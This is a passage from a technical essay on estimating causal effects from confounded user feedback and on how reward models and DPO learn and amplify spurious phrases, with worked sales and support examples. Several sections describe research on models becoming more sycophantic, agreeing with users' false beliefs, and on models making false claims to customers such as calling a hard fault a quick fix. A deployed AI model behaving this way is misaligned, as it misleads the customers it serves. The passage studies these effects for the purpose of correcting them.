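The same method does not correct the bias from "If I made your day, please leave a rating." The company sees that 34% of customers who heard the phrase left a rating, so it gives each rating a weight of 1/0.34. Because all the weights are equal, the estimate remains 82%. The correct weights would be 1/0.4 for satisfied customers and 1/0.2 for dissatisfied ones. To calculate them, the company would have to know how many of the customers who left no rating were satisfied.

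The log is consistent with very different answers to that question. For conversations with the phrase, it contains 280 good ratings, 60 bad ones and 660 blanks. Those numbers could come from 700 satisfied customers of whom 40% answered, or from 500 of whom 56% did. If all the customers who left no rating were dissatisfied, the true satisfaction rate would be 28%, and if all were satisfied, it would be 94%. Without the phrase, the range is 14% to 94%. The phrase could therefore have no effect, raise satisfaction by as much as 80 percentage points, or lower it by as much as 66.

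Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated both kinds of missing outcome. They took 10,232 answers on 18 topics from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored every answer, and counted 62.5% of the answers as good. Then they hid most of the scores to imitate users who give no feedback. When response rates differed only by topic, the plain average of the remaining feedback was 2.5 points off, and weighting by topic cut the error to 0.2 points. When dissatisfied users were also up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, the plain average was 36 points too low, and the weighted average was still 25 points too low.

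More elaborate statistical models alone didn't solve the problem, because each topic has two observed numbers (the count of ratings and the count of good ones) but three unknowns (the quality of the answers and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users). Morandi and Viswanathan therefore added outside assumptions. They assumed that satisfied users respond about 7% of the time and dissatisfied ones about 2.5 times as often, and let both figures vary by topic. Their estimate of quality rose to 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%.

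They say an operator can read such figures off any feedback channel. But a dashboard shows the ratio of complaints to compliments, which depends partly on how many users are dissatisfied, and that is what the operator wants to find out. The assumed 7% also equals the average baseline response rate built into the simulation. When satisfied and dissatisfied users responded equally often, the assumptions were wrong, and the estimate was off by 12.5 points while simple weighting was nearly exact.

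A company can improve its estimate by collecting some of the missing outcomes. It could pick 100 silent customers at random from the chats with the phrase and phone them until they answer. About 64 would say they were satisfied, because 420 of the 660 silent customers are. Combining the two groups gives an estimated satisfaction rate of 0.34 × 82% + 0.66 × 64% = 70%, with a standard error of about three points. If many of those customers don't pick up, the original problem returns on a smaller scale.

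The other option is to use an outcome that is recorded for every conversation. Crisis Text Line had ratings for only 29% of its conversations but knew for all of them whether they came to a proper close. A company may have to choose between an outcome that covers every conversation and one that is closer to what it cares about.

### CausalRM

In *CausalRM* (March 2026), Wang, Pan and colleagues try to train reward models on clicks, copies and upvotes. They identify two problems with this feedback: some of it doesn't match what the user preferred, and users tend to give feedback on responses they feel strongly about. CausalRM corrects the first with a noise-aware loss and the second by weighting each example according to its propensity, the probability that a user gives feedback on that response.

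A noise-aware loss takes account of how often feedback is wrong. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, a later paper with some of the same authors, write out a loss of this kind. Let $\mu(x)$ be the probability that a user who likes response $x$ leaves negative feedback, and $\nu(x)$ the probability that one who dislikes it leaves positive feedback. With $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ for the ordinary losses on a positive and a negative label, the corrected losses are

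$$\tilde\ell_1 = \frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_1 - \mu\,\ell_0}{1-\mu-\nu}, \qquad \tilde\ell_0 = \frac{(1-\mu)\,\ell_0 - \nu\,\ell_1}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

Suppose a fifth of dissatisfied customers click thumbs-up out of politeness, and satisfied customers never click thumbs-down, so $\nu = 0.2$ and $\mu = 0$. The loss for a thumbs-up stays $\ell_1$, and the loss for a thumbs-down becomes $1.25\,\ell_0 - 0.25\,\ell_1$. Averaged over dissatisfied customers, the loss is $0.8 \times (1.25\,\ell_0 - 0.25\,\ell_1) + 0.2\,\ell_1 = \ell_0$, the same as if they had all clicked thumbs-down.

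The correction requires accurate error rates, and Pan and colleagues note that when these rates vary between responses, they generally can't be identified from noisy feedback alone. CleanRM estimates them from a small set of clean labels, 5% of the training data in its main experiments. When one error rate was used for all responses instead, the reward model's R² on HelpSteer, a dataset of annotated answers, fell from 0.34 to 0.10. R² measures how much of the variation in true preferences the scores explain; 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A sales team would have the same problem if a phrase made customers feel they ought to be polite, because the error rate would be higher in chats containing that phrase.

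The propensity weight can correct for strong feelings only if the response itself largely determines them. If everybody dislikes an answer and therefore rates it more often, a model can learn from the text that such answers attract feedback and give each rating less weight. But in support chats, customers often react differently to the same words. "This is a quick fix" pleases a customer like Maya, whose export needs one tick in a box, and would infuriate one like Paul, whose database is damaged. If pleased customers rate more often, a weight based on the phrase alone is the same for both ratings and doesn't remove the bias.

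CausalRM's weighting corrects for differences in how likely users are to give feedback, but not for an agent's reasons for choosing a reply. If a company knew the outcome of every sales call, every propensity for feedback would be 1 and the weights would change nothing. The useless annual-plan phrase would still have the 1.39 points it got from callers who were ready to buy.

CausalRM's feedback was almost certainly simulated. Wang and colleagues tested their reward models on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, public datasets in which people or GPT-4 judged the answers. These judgments aren't clicks, copies or upvotes from users, so the researchers would have had to generate such feedback from them. CleanRM did this on the same three datasets by flipping known labels. Simulation lets researchers check a reward model against the true preference behind every missing or mistaken label.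 But they also decide why labels go missing, so a method can do well because its assumptions resemble theirs.

The best-known results concern language models trained with the new reward models. Wang and colleagues report gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two tests of how safely a model responds to harmful requests. In CleanRM, such percentages are relative to the safety score of a model trained with a naive reward model, which uses the feedback without correction. CausalRM scored 0.865 on WildGuardMix. If its percentages are calculated the same way, the naive method scored about 0.58, which would make this a large improvement in safety training on simulated feedback. Neither benchmark measures whether a customer bought something or had a problem solved.

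The naive method is also easy to beat. In CleanRM's experiments, each of the 20 competing methods for noisy labels had a higher R² than the naive method on all three datasets. On HarmBench, CleanRM raised one model's safety score by 19%, from 0.665 to 0.794, but that was only 6% higher than the score of the best competitor tested.

### Clicks and copies without clear negatives

With a survey, the company at least knows which customers didn't respond. When the outcome is a click, no click could mean that the user disliked the answer or that they liked it and did nothing.

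Unmatched sales create the same ambiguity. Suppose 10% of customers buy after a chat, whatever the agent says. The company can match half of those sales to the right chat, or 90% if the agent asks, "What's your email, so I can send you the details?" The recorded sale rate is then 9% with the question and 5% without it. The question gets a score of 0.63 in preference pairs because the company records every unmatched sale as a lost one.

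Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, address this problem with a method called ImplicitRM. They assume that a user copies an answer only if the user likes it and is inclined to act. One model estimates the probability $p$ of liking the answer, and another estimates the probability $a$ of acting. The two conditions divide users into four groups, and only users who meet both have a recorded outcome.

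If 70% of users like an answer ($p = 0.7$) and 40% of those users copy it ($a = 0.4$), then 28% of all users copy it, 42% like it but don't copy it, and 30% don't like it. So a user who didn't copy the answer has a 42/72 = 58% chance of having liked it. ImplicitRM counts the uncopied answer as 58% of a positive example and 42% of a negative one, updates both models, and repeats the calculation with their new estimates.

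Wang and colleagues simulated the feedback, again from HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. They compared ImplicitRM with 15 other methods, including propensity weighting, doubly robust estimation and several methods for data with positive examples but no confirmed negatives. ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF it reached 0.79, against 0.75 for the best competitor and 0.55 for a naive model that treated missing feedback as a dislike. Its advantage over the naive model was larger when more liked answers received no feedback. On UltraFeedback, the advantage was about 0.65 when users acted on 10% of the answers they liked and 0.10 when they acted on 90%.

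The simulation left out much of what makes real clicks hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues motivate the method by noting that people often copy good factual answers but seldom copy good conversation. In their simulated data, however, the chance of copying depended on whether the user liked the answer, and they then hid or restored copies at random to set the overall rate. Liked answers of every type were therefore about equally likely to have a recorded copy. The derivation also assumes that, once the text is known, whether a user acts on an answer is unrelated to whether they liked it.

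The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased requires correct probabilities for the four groups, which can't be determined from clicks alone. A copy rate of 28% fits $p = 0.7$ and $a = 0.4$ as well as it fits $p = 0.4$ and $a = 0.7$. The two models are interchangeable in the training formulas, so swapping them leaves the total loss unchanged. In the sales example, the company can't determine from the formulas whether asking for an email persuaded more people to buy or only made their purchases easier to trace. It could find out by asking a random sample of buyers at checkout whether they had chatted with an agent, and looking up those chats.

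## What counts as the effect of a phrase

Suppose a company has solved all of these problems, so it knows how every chat ended and its software randomly picks which reply each customer gets. "The effect of saying X" can still mean several things, because replies that contain a phrase usually differ from those that don't in other ways too.

The phrase "I completely understand" makes a reply longer and warmer. Suppose that 80% of replies with the phrase also explain the refund terms, compared with 30% of replies without it. Suppose also that 40% of customers renew after a reply with neither the phrase nor the explanation, and that the phrase adds 4 percentage points and the explanation adds 20. Customers then renew 60% of the time after a reply with the phrase and 46% of the time after one without it. Because the software assigned the replies at random, differences among customers or agents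 don't explain this 14-point gap, but only 4 points of it come from the phrase.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, call the 4 points an isolated effect and the 14 points a natural effect. If $c$ stands for everything in a reply except the phrase, the isolated effect is

$$\tau_{\text{iso}} = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim P^*}\big[\,Y(1,c) - Y(0,c)\,\big]$$

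where 1 and 0 mark whether the phrase is there. The rest of the reply follows the same distribution $P^*$ in both cases. For the natural effect, the rest of the reply varies with the phrase as it does in the logs. A company that adds "I completely understand" to its existing replies gains 4 points, and it gains nothing from the explanations that usually come with the phrase.

### Exact words, perceived properties and habits

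The narrowest meaning is the effect of one exact text. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, use the example of an instructor who wants her catalog description to attract more students to explain why this effect is seldom worth studying. Almost no description appears twice in the university's records, so there is nothing to compare any one of them with. Knowing the best description wouldn't help either, since courses can't all use the same one. The instructor needs to know which features of a description raise enrollment and which of those she can change. She can't change the course's subject, but she can describe it more directly or concretely.

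Style is harder to separate from content in service conversations, because many phrases make a claim. "This is a quick fix" sounds cheerful, but it also describes the fault. Agents mostly say it when it is true, so at best we can learn from the logs what effect it has when said truthfully. A model that says it to Paul, whose database is damaged, is making a false claim with the same words. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) assumes, among other things, that the treatments whose effects it estimates have no hidden versions like these.

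A phrase may also work only while it is rare. Suppose "I don't normally do this, but..." makes customers 10 points more likely to renew the first time they hear it and 5 points less likely after that. If 5% of the customers who hear it from human agents have heard it before, its average effect is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 = 9.25 points. A model trained on those chats may start using it in every chat. If 80% of customers have written in before, and so have already heard it, the average effect becomes 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2 points. Randomizing the phrase in a small share of chats wouldn't reveal this drop, because the phrase would stay rare during the trial.

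The effect of a speaker's general habit is different again, because the habit may reflect a skill. For example, Crisis Text Line counselors who tended to write long messages may have been more skilled.

Training a language model requires estimating the effect of properties that customers perceive in its replies. The choice between two finished replies depends on $\tau(s;a,b)$ for those exact words, but the model will rarely write a reply that is already in the logs, so it has to learn from what replies have in common. The effect should also be measured with the rest of the reply as the model would write it. If the model always explains the refund terms, with or without "I completely understand", the effect of adding that phrase is 4 points.

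### The writer's intent and the reader's perception

Pryzant and colleagues worked out when one can learn the effect of a property such as politeness from logs. They distinguish the property the writer intends, $T$, from the one the reader perceives, $\tilde T$. They want to know the effect of telling writers to be polite. But the reader produces the outcome, so they estimate the effect of perceived politeness and ask when the two effects are equal.

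Let $\tilde Z$ be everything else that the reader takes from the text $W$ and that affects the outcome. The effect of perceived politeness is then

$$\psi = \mathbb{E}_W\Big[\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid \tilde T=1,\tilde Z] - \mathbb{E}[Y\mid \tilde T=0,\tilde Z]\,\Big]$$

This is backdoor adjustment, with the rest of the text as the confounder. The text must contain everything that affects both perceived politeness and the outcome. There must also be overlap, meaning that readers sometimes perceive a text as polite and sometimes don't, whatever else it conveys. The result equals the effect of the writer's intent only if readers perceive what the writer meant.

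In a support log, the first requirement is the hardest to meet because agents like Tom react to things on their screens that the text leaves out. Intent and perception can differ too, as when "Thank you so much for your patience" comes across as sarcastic. When readers perceive the same text differently, *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2024) proposes using a property's actual presence in the text as an instrument for its perception.

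An analyst usually has neither intent nor perception, only a label from a word list or a classifier. Pryzant and colleagues proved that, after correct adjustment for the rest of the text, labeling errors multiply the effect among otherwise similar texts by

$$1 - \epsilon_0 - \epsilon_1$$

Here $\epsilon_0$ is the share of texts labeled polite that readers don't find polite, and $\epsilon_1$ is the share of texts labeled not polite that they do find polite. With 10% errors of each kind, a 20-point effect appears as 16 points. If the labels are better than chance and politeness doesn't help with some texts while hurting with others, errors can shrink the estimated effect but not reverse it. If the analysis doesn't adjust for the text, errors can bias the estimate in either direction.

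The TextCause algorithm first trains a classifier on labels from the word list and uses it to find texts that have the property but none of the listed words. It then trains DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict each text's outcome with and without the property. The estimated effect is the average difference between the two predictions.

To test TextCause, Pryzant and colleagues took 17,000 real Amazon reviews of music products and simulated whether each led to a click. Across eight settings, a positive review raised the chance of a click by 8 to 19 percentage points. An unadjusted comparison based on the word list underestimated this effect by 1.9 to 5.5 points, while TextCause was off by at most 0.8 points. Neither of its stages did nearly as well alone.

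In a harder case, positive reviews lowered the chance of a click by 15.0 points, but adjusting only for product type gave an estimated increase of 6.3 points. TextCause estimated an increase of 0.5 points, with a standard error of 1.3. This mostly removes the false benefit, but a company relying on the estimate would still conclude that a very harmful property was harmless. All methods became unreliable when fewer than 80% of the labels were correct.

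The main test was easier than a real log in one respect, because TextCause received the simulated confounder (whether the product was a CD) as a separate input and didn't have to find it in the text. Neubrander and colleagues later tested TextCause on about 13,500 Amazon reviews of health products, with confounders drawn from the reviews' content. Its estimates were off by 15 points with weak confounding and 24 with strong confounding, almost the same as an unadjusted comparison, which was off by 15 and 23.

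### When the text gives the phrase away

To measure the effect of "This is a quick fix", an analyst wants to compare replies that are alike except for the phrase. Adjusting for the full text makes this comparison impossible, because two replies with the same text either both contain the phrase or both lack it. Gui and Veitch (2022) point out in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* that, given the full text, the propensity (here, the probability that a reply contains the phrase) is always 0 or 1.

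Leaving the phrase itself out may not be enough, because the surrounding words can reveal it. Neubrander and colleagues give a bound on how much overlap can remain. Let $R$ be the lowest error rate with which any classifier could tell, from the information used for adjustment, whether a text has the property. For any margin $\alpha$ below one half,

$$P\big(\alpha \le e \le 1-\alpha\big) \le \frac{R}{\alpha}$$

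where $e$ is the propensity given that information. Suppose a classifier can tell from the rest of a reply, with only 1% errors, whether the phrase was there. At most 10% of replies can then have a propensity between 10% and 90%. The reason is simple: a classifier is wrong at least 10% of the time on replies in that range, so if there were more of them, its overall error rate would be above 1%.

Sometimes the analyst's choice of information is the only reason replies with and without a phrase can't be matched. If agents say "I completely understand" more or less at random, similar replies exist with and without it, and a representation that omits the phrase can match them. But agents say "Your refund is on its way" only when they have granted a refund, and no representation can supply examples of the phrase without one.

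### Keeping something to compare

Gui and Veitch reduce each text to two numbers, its predicted outcome with the property and its predicted outcome without it, and calculate the propensity from these alone. Two replies with very different wording can have the same pair of predictions, say a 34% chance of a sale with the phrase and 30% without it, so an analyst can compare them. Words that reveal the phrase but have no bearing on the outcome do not affect the propensity.

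In simulations with 10,685 music reviews, their estimator had less bias than one adapted from Pryzant and colleagues in seven of eight settings. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true effect 57% to 87% of the time, which is still too low but much better than the older method's 0% to 2%. The estimator also depends on how well its two predictions leave out the property. When Neubrander and colleagues tried the method on the health-product reviews, only 2% to 6% of texts had propensities between 10% and 90%.

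Their own remedy hides the words that define the property while the model learns to represent the text. "I loved this book" and "I hated this movie" then each have a blank in place of the verb, so the model has to rely on what is left, such as the type of product. This kept 87% to 98% of the reviews between those propensities. It reduced the error from 15 points to 3, and from 23 points to 10 under strong confounding, where over two-fifths of the bias remained. Hiding words works better for a fixed phrase than for a tone, because no list can include every word that conveys a tone.

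Removing everything that predicts the property would also remove information about confounders, because they predict it too. In another simulation, Neubrander and colleagues erased all linear traces of the property from their representation. Overlap was then nearly perfect, but the estimates had the same bias as an unadjusted comparison.

Imai and Nakamura generate texts with an open language model, or have it repeat existing texts word for word, and use the model's internal representation of each text. From these representations they learn a summary that predicts the outcome, then use it to calculate propensities. Their key assumption is separability, meaning the property could change without changing the other features that matter. In their example, a politician's biography could mention military service or omit it with everything else the same. The phrase "This is a quick fix" may violate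 this assumption, because adding it when the fault is still hard to fix makes the response false.

They applied the method to 5,291 ratings of candidates' biographies on a scale from 0 to 100. An earlier experiment had assigned the biographies to readers at random, so the only confounders were other features of the text. They estimated that military service raised ratings by 4.9 points. Two older methods, based on the work of Pryzant and colleagues and of Gui and Veitch, gave estimates of −4.3 and +45.7. Nobody knows the true effect, but 45.7 is hard to believe. The range of estimates shows how much the choice of adjustment can matter even with random assignment.

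Pryzant and colleagues studied whether polite consumer complaints to a US regulator got a response within 15 days more often. The unadjusted difference was 3 percentage points, and TextCause's estimate was 10. Gui and Veitch reran the study and got −4 points without adjustment and 20 with it. Both studies started from matched pairs of complaints, one with a timely response and one with a late response, so even a correct estimate wouldn't show how much politeness raises the rate of timely responses for complaints in general.

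An analyst can at least check how fragile an estimate is. Lin and colleagues show that a richer representation predicts outcomes better but tends to have worse overlap, and they give a bound on the bias that depends on both:

$$|\text{bias}| \le \sigma\,\nu\,C_Y\,C_D$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the mean squared error of the outcome predictions, and $\nu^2$ is the average squared weight, which grows as overlap gets worse. The analyst must choose $C_Y$ and $C_D$, which describe how strongly the omitted parts of the text relate to the outcome and to the property. The estimated effect divided by $\sigma\nu$ measures how much omitted information it would take to change the effect's sign. Lin and colleagues tried this on Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, for which a clinical trial had measured the true difference. Nearly all of their representations gave the right sign, but every 95% interval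 included zero.

Wibisono and Wang use the data to choose the property. Their method searches for the feature with the largest effect among those that are neither too rare nor too common in any context, so overlap is part of the definition. An analyst can restrict the search to stylistic features. This could help a company decide which phrases to study, but the ranking is causal only if the company has recorded the confounders.

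### Rewriting one property at a time

A language model can also write the missing comparison. Given Tom's reply, it can remove "This is a quick fix" and try to leave the rest unchanged. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review of the field, suggested generating such texts for randomized experiments. Giving both versions to a reward model and comparing the scores is cheaper than running an experiment.

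The rewriting model also tends to make other changes. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4o to change one property of a text and nothing else, and found that it also corrected typos. In one test, they added typos to movie reviews that began with a vowel and had GPT-4o rewrite them to begin with a consonant. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, as if beginning with a vowel had lowered the score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so the increase had come from correcting the typos.

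RATE therefore compares a rewrite with a rewrite of the rewrite. For a reply $y$ that has the property, the difference is

$$\delta = R\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score for a reply to $x$, and $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ and $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ are rewrites of $y$ without and with the property. Both texts have now had their typos corrected. Unintended changes cancel on average if they don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their influence on the score simply adds to that of the property. The first condition is doubtful for length, because shortening a reply tends to remove details and lengthening it tends to add them. Still, Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length on leading reward models than plain comparisons did, so some reported length bias may come from the comparison.

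Even a perfect rewrite measures only a phrase's effect on the reward model's score. In the bookkeeping example, adding the useless phrase "This is a quick fix" to Ines's reply to Paul, and changing nothing else, raises the score by 1.6 points. This is a correct estimate of the phrase's causal effect on the score, but adding the phrase does not repair Paul's damaged database.

Several methods go further and retrain the reward model on rewritten pairs. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, started from 50,000 public preference pairs in which the preferred answer was longer. GPT-4o-mini wrote versions of the answers with the same content but a different length. For 47% of the pairs, these changes reversed a reward model's ranking more than half the time. Kim and colleagues then retrained on pairs of answers with similar lengths. If shortening the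 preferred answer had made it lose, they labeled the other answer the winner, without asking anyone to judge the new pair.

A language model trained with the new reward model wrote answers about half as long, and its length-adjusted win rate against a larger model rose from 19% to 37%. The reward model itself improved less than these results suggest. On pairs where people had preferred a much shorter answer, its accuracy rose from 25% to 49%, which means it had stopped favoring length but still picked the preferred answer no more often than chance.

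*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method that adds a suspect feature to the rejected reply and keeps the original label. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also uses rewritten examples aimed at particular biases. A company that kept the original outcome label would be assuming that the customer would still have said no after hearing the added phrase, which is what it wants to find out.

In the sales example, the useless annual-plan phrase won 100,000 pairs and lost 25,000, and another 40,000 pairs had it in neither call. If the company copies every pair whose loser lacks the phrase and adds the phrase to the loser in each copy, those 40,000 pairs produce 40,000 new losses for the phrase, and its score falls from 1.39 to $\ln(100/65) \approx 0.43$. With three copies of each pair, the score is $\ln(100/145) \approx -0.37$. The score depends on how many copies the company adds, and it would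 be the same for a phrase with the same counts that did persuade people to buy.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when several misleading features occur together, suppressing one can make a reward model rely more on the others. It cites earlier work in which two corrections for length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer. A sales model that no longer gets credit for the annual-plan phrase could rely on "Which card would you like to use?" instead, because agents also ask that mostly when callers are ready to buy.

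Rewriting a reply provides evidence about customers only if customers respond to the rewritten text. Imai and Nakamura suggest checking separability by altering a single feature, and they note that this requires new outcome data for the altered texts. A company would therefore need to send the original reply to some customers and the rewritten one to others, chosen at random.

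## What models learn from confounded outcomes

If a company skips that test and trains on its logs as they are, the model learns the false associations in the labels and may use a useless phrase more often than the company's agents did. Loghmani measured this on forum posts and news headlines, which aren't conversations. A headline writer can't react to each reader as an agent reacts to a customer, so the confounding in sales and support logs is probably worse.

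### The Monday test

On Academia Stack Exchange, a forum where users vote on answers, answers posted on Mondays get higher scores on average than those posted on Fridays. Questions show the same weekly pattern, which closely follows the number of views. This is probably because more people visit early in the week, not because people write better on Mondays.

Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every answer posted on a Monday. No voter had seen the phrase, so it can't have affected any score. He then trained a small model of 360 million parameters in two stages. First, he used supervised fine-tuning to teach it to imitate answers to 5,000 questions. Second, he used DPO on 11,886 pairs of answers to the same question, with the higher-scored answer as the winner. Among pairs with one Monday answer, that answer won 958 times and lost 887 times.

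Finally, he had the model answer 3,000 new questions after each stage and counted how many answers contained each word.

| | "Happy" | "Monday" |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.13% | 0.07% |
| After supervised training | 13.69% | 9.05% |
| After DPO | 21.22% | 11.78% |

Supervised training reproduced the greeting at roughly its rate in the data, where about one answer in seven came from a Monday. DPO then made "Happy" about 50% more common. The word counts are only a rough measure of the greeting, since many answers contained "Happy" without "Monday". Both increases were statistically significant when averaged over 25 runs, although single runs varied by several percentage points.

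However, all 25 runs used the same pairs, and the skew in those pairs is slight. Monday answers won 51.9% of the time, and 1,845 tosses of a fair coin would be at least that uneven about one time in ten. Chance, as well as Monday's visitors, may therefore have contributed to the excess. DPO amplifies a skew in its training pairs regardless of the cause.

### Why optimization amplifies a marker

Suppose a share $q$ of the training answers start with a phrase, and the model starts its answers that way with probability $p$. The supervised loss for this choice is

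$$-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = q$. Imitation therefore aims to reproduce the rate in the data. The model's output will match that rate if the company samples words according to their probabilities, as Loghmani did. If the company always takes the likeliest wording instead, a phrase with a probability of 60% appears every time. Supervised training can also overshoot in other ways: *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites image classifiers that exaggerated the link between gender and activity in their training data.

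Preference training has a different target. Its exact solution multiplies the reference probability of each reply by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so a phrase worth $w$ points changes its odds to

$$\text{odds}_{\text{new}} = \text{odds}_{\text{ref}} \times e^{w/\beta}$$

In the Monday test, $\beta$ was 0.1, so points are multiplied by ten in the exponent. If the greeting were the only feature, it would be worth $\ln(958/887) \approx 0.077$ points. The greeting's odds would then rise by a factor of $e^{0.77} \approx 2.16$, and its frequency would rise from 13.7% to about 25%. The observed 21.2% is reasonably close, given that real training stops short of the exact solution and the answers differed in many other ways.

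The effect is larger when confounding is stronger. The useless annual-plan phrase occurred in half of all calls and earned $\ln 4$ points. A model that imitates all the calls uses the phrase half the time, and one that imitates only the sold calls uses it in 250 of 350 calls, or 71%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exact solution of preference training multiplies the odds of the phrase by $4^{10}$, or about a million. Even if the reference model used the phrase in one call in a thousand, the trained model would use it in 99.9% of calls.

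Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a general formula. Let $g$ be 1 if a reply shows some behavior and 0 if it doesn't. In the notation used here, training changes the behavior's frequency by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)$$

A behavior becomes more common if the reference model's replies that contain it get higher exponential weights, on average, than those that don't. When optimization is weak, its frequency changes by approximately $p(1-p)\Delta/\beta$, where $p$ is the original frequency and $\Delta$ is the average score of replies with the behavior minus that of replies without it. A phrase that the reference model never uses can't spread this way, however high its score. Stronger optimization gives more weight to the highest-scoring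 replies, so a few of them can make the frequency change in the opposite direction to the sign of $\Delta$.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether choosing answers by reward model score increases or reduces sycophancy (here, agreement with a user's false belief). For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, the chosen answer became more sycophantic on the questions where agreement scored higher on average, and less sycophantic on the rest. A company can therefore amplify a useless phrase even if it uses a confounded reward model only to choose among candidate replies and retrains nothing.

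### How much amplification to expect

The formula for the odds is a poor predictor of what a model learns when a feature is closely linked to the rest of the text. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) trained models on judgments from 227 real annotators, who favored longer answers and answers with Markdown formatting by almost the same margin (log odds of 0.99 and 0.98). DPO made a small model's answers 96 tokens longer, from an average of 289, but raised the share with Markdown only from 58% to 62%, which is within the variation between runs.

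A marker that is easy to add or leave out can spread much further. In another test, Ferrara and colleagues ended each answer with a signature and simulated annotators who favored names typical of women. DPO raised the probability of such names from 50% in the reference model to 96%. Stock phrases in sales calls are more like signatures than formatting.

DPO isn't always riskier than supervised training. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* compared supervised training with preference-based methods at two levels of spurious correlation. Preference-based methods could be relatively robust in mathematical reasoning, while supervised training held up better in complex tasks that depended on context.

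Collecting more of the same data doesn't solve the problem. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyzes it for a simplified class of language models. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways DPO can come to rely on a spurious feature. The feature may be more common among winners, or it may occur alongside a feature that matters and receive some of its credit. Both depend on the distribution of the pairs, not their number. In a neural network experiment from *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, accuracy on a test that reversed the spurious correlations stayed near 25% whether training used 2,000 pairs or 128,000.

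Their remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good replies that differ in the spurious feature, with the winner chosen at random. For the Monday test, a tie would be the same answer with and without "Happy Monday!" With 10,000 ties added, the greeting would have about 5,958 wins and 5,887 losses, and the odds formula would predict a frequency of 15% instead of 25%. The later paper needs fewer ties because it selects those on which the trained model's scores for the two versions differ most.

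Ferrara and colleagues instead add a separate parameter to DPO that can account for wins by responses with a feature the user names. This removed 81% to 95% of the shift toward the planted names and about half of the lengthening. They also prove that one can't tell from the votes whether a feature makes answers better or all annotators wrongly favor it. By default, their method keeps the feature about as common as it is in the reference model's answers.

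Both remedies require someone to decide in advance that the feature is worthless. In the earlier example, "You can cancel at any time" raised sales by ten points, so a company that made ties with this phrase would train the model to ignore a phrase that works. Using the extra parameter is more cautious, because it would leave the phrase at its old frequency until the company had tested it.

### Headlines with and without an experiment

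Loghmani studied how much a model can learn from logs that are confounded but not useless. The data came from Upworthy, a news site that showed different headlines for the same story to randomly chosen visitors. These experiments reliably test which headline attracted more clicks.

He trained one set of models to pick the winner in 24,842 pairs of headlines, each pair drawn from a single experiment. He trained the other set to predict a single headline's click rate. To imitate an ordinary log, he gave this second set only one randomly chosen headline from each experiment, with its click rate. Both sets then ranked the headlines in 8,387 pairs from experiments that were not used to train either set.

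The largest language model, with 12 billion parameters, reached an AUC of 0.82 when trained on experiments and 0.74 when trained on the imitation log. (AUC measures ranking quality, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.) The log therefore contained a good deal of useful information about headlines. Larger models did better with both kinds of data, but the gap stayed about the same.

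Confounding is only one possible reason for the gap. The log contained 7,285 headlines, about 26% of the 27,745 in the experimental training data, and no direct comparisons between headlines for the same story. The confounding was also fairly mild. Click rates varied with the month and the topic, but the model received the story's summary and date along with the headline. A support log has no equally good record of what Tom saw on his screen. The 0.74 is therefore encouraging for headlines but is weak evidence of how well a model would rank replies in a support chat.

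### Choosing the strength of regularization

Regularization, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small, is a common defense against learning accidental patterns. Loghmani used ridge regularization, which adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. A company normally tries several values of $\lambda$ and picks the one with the lowest error on validation data held back from training.

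For the headline log, the model scored best on the validation data at $\lambda = 18{,}000$ but ranked the experimental pairs best at $\lambda = 50{,}000$. Because the validation data came from the same log, the model could improve its validation score by predicting that some months bring more clicks. Its predictions followed the monthly pattern closely at moderate penalties and less closely at stronger ones. The best ranking came at a penalty well above the point where this drop occurred. Larger models generally needed stronger penalties.

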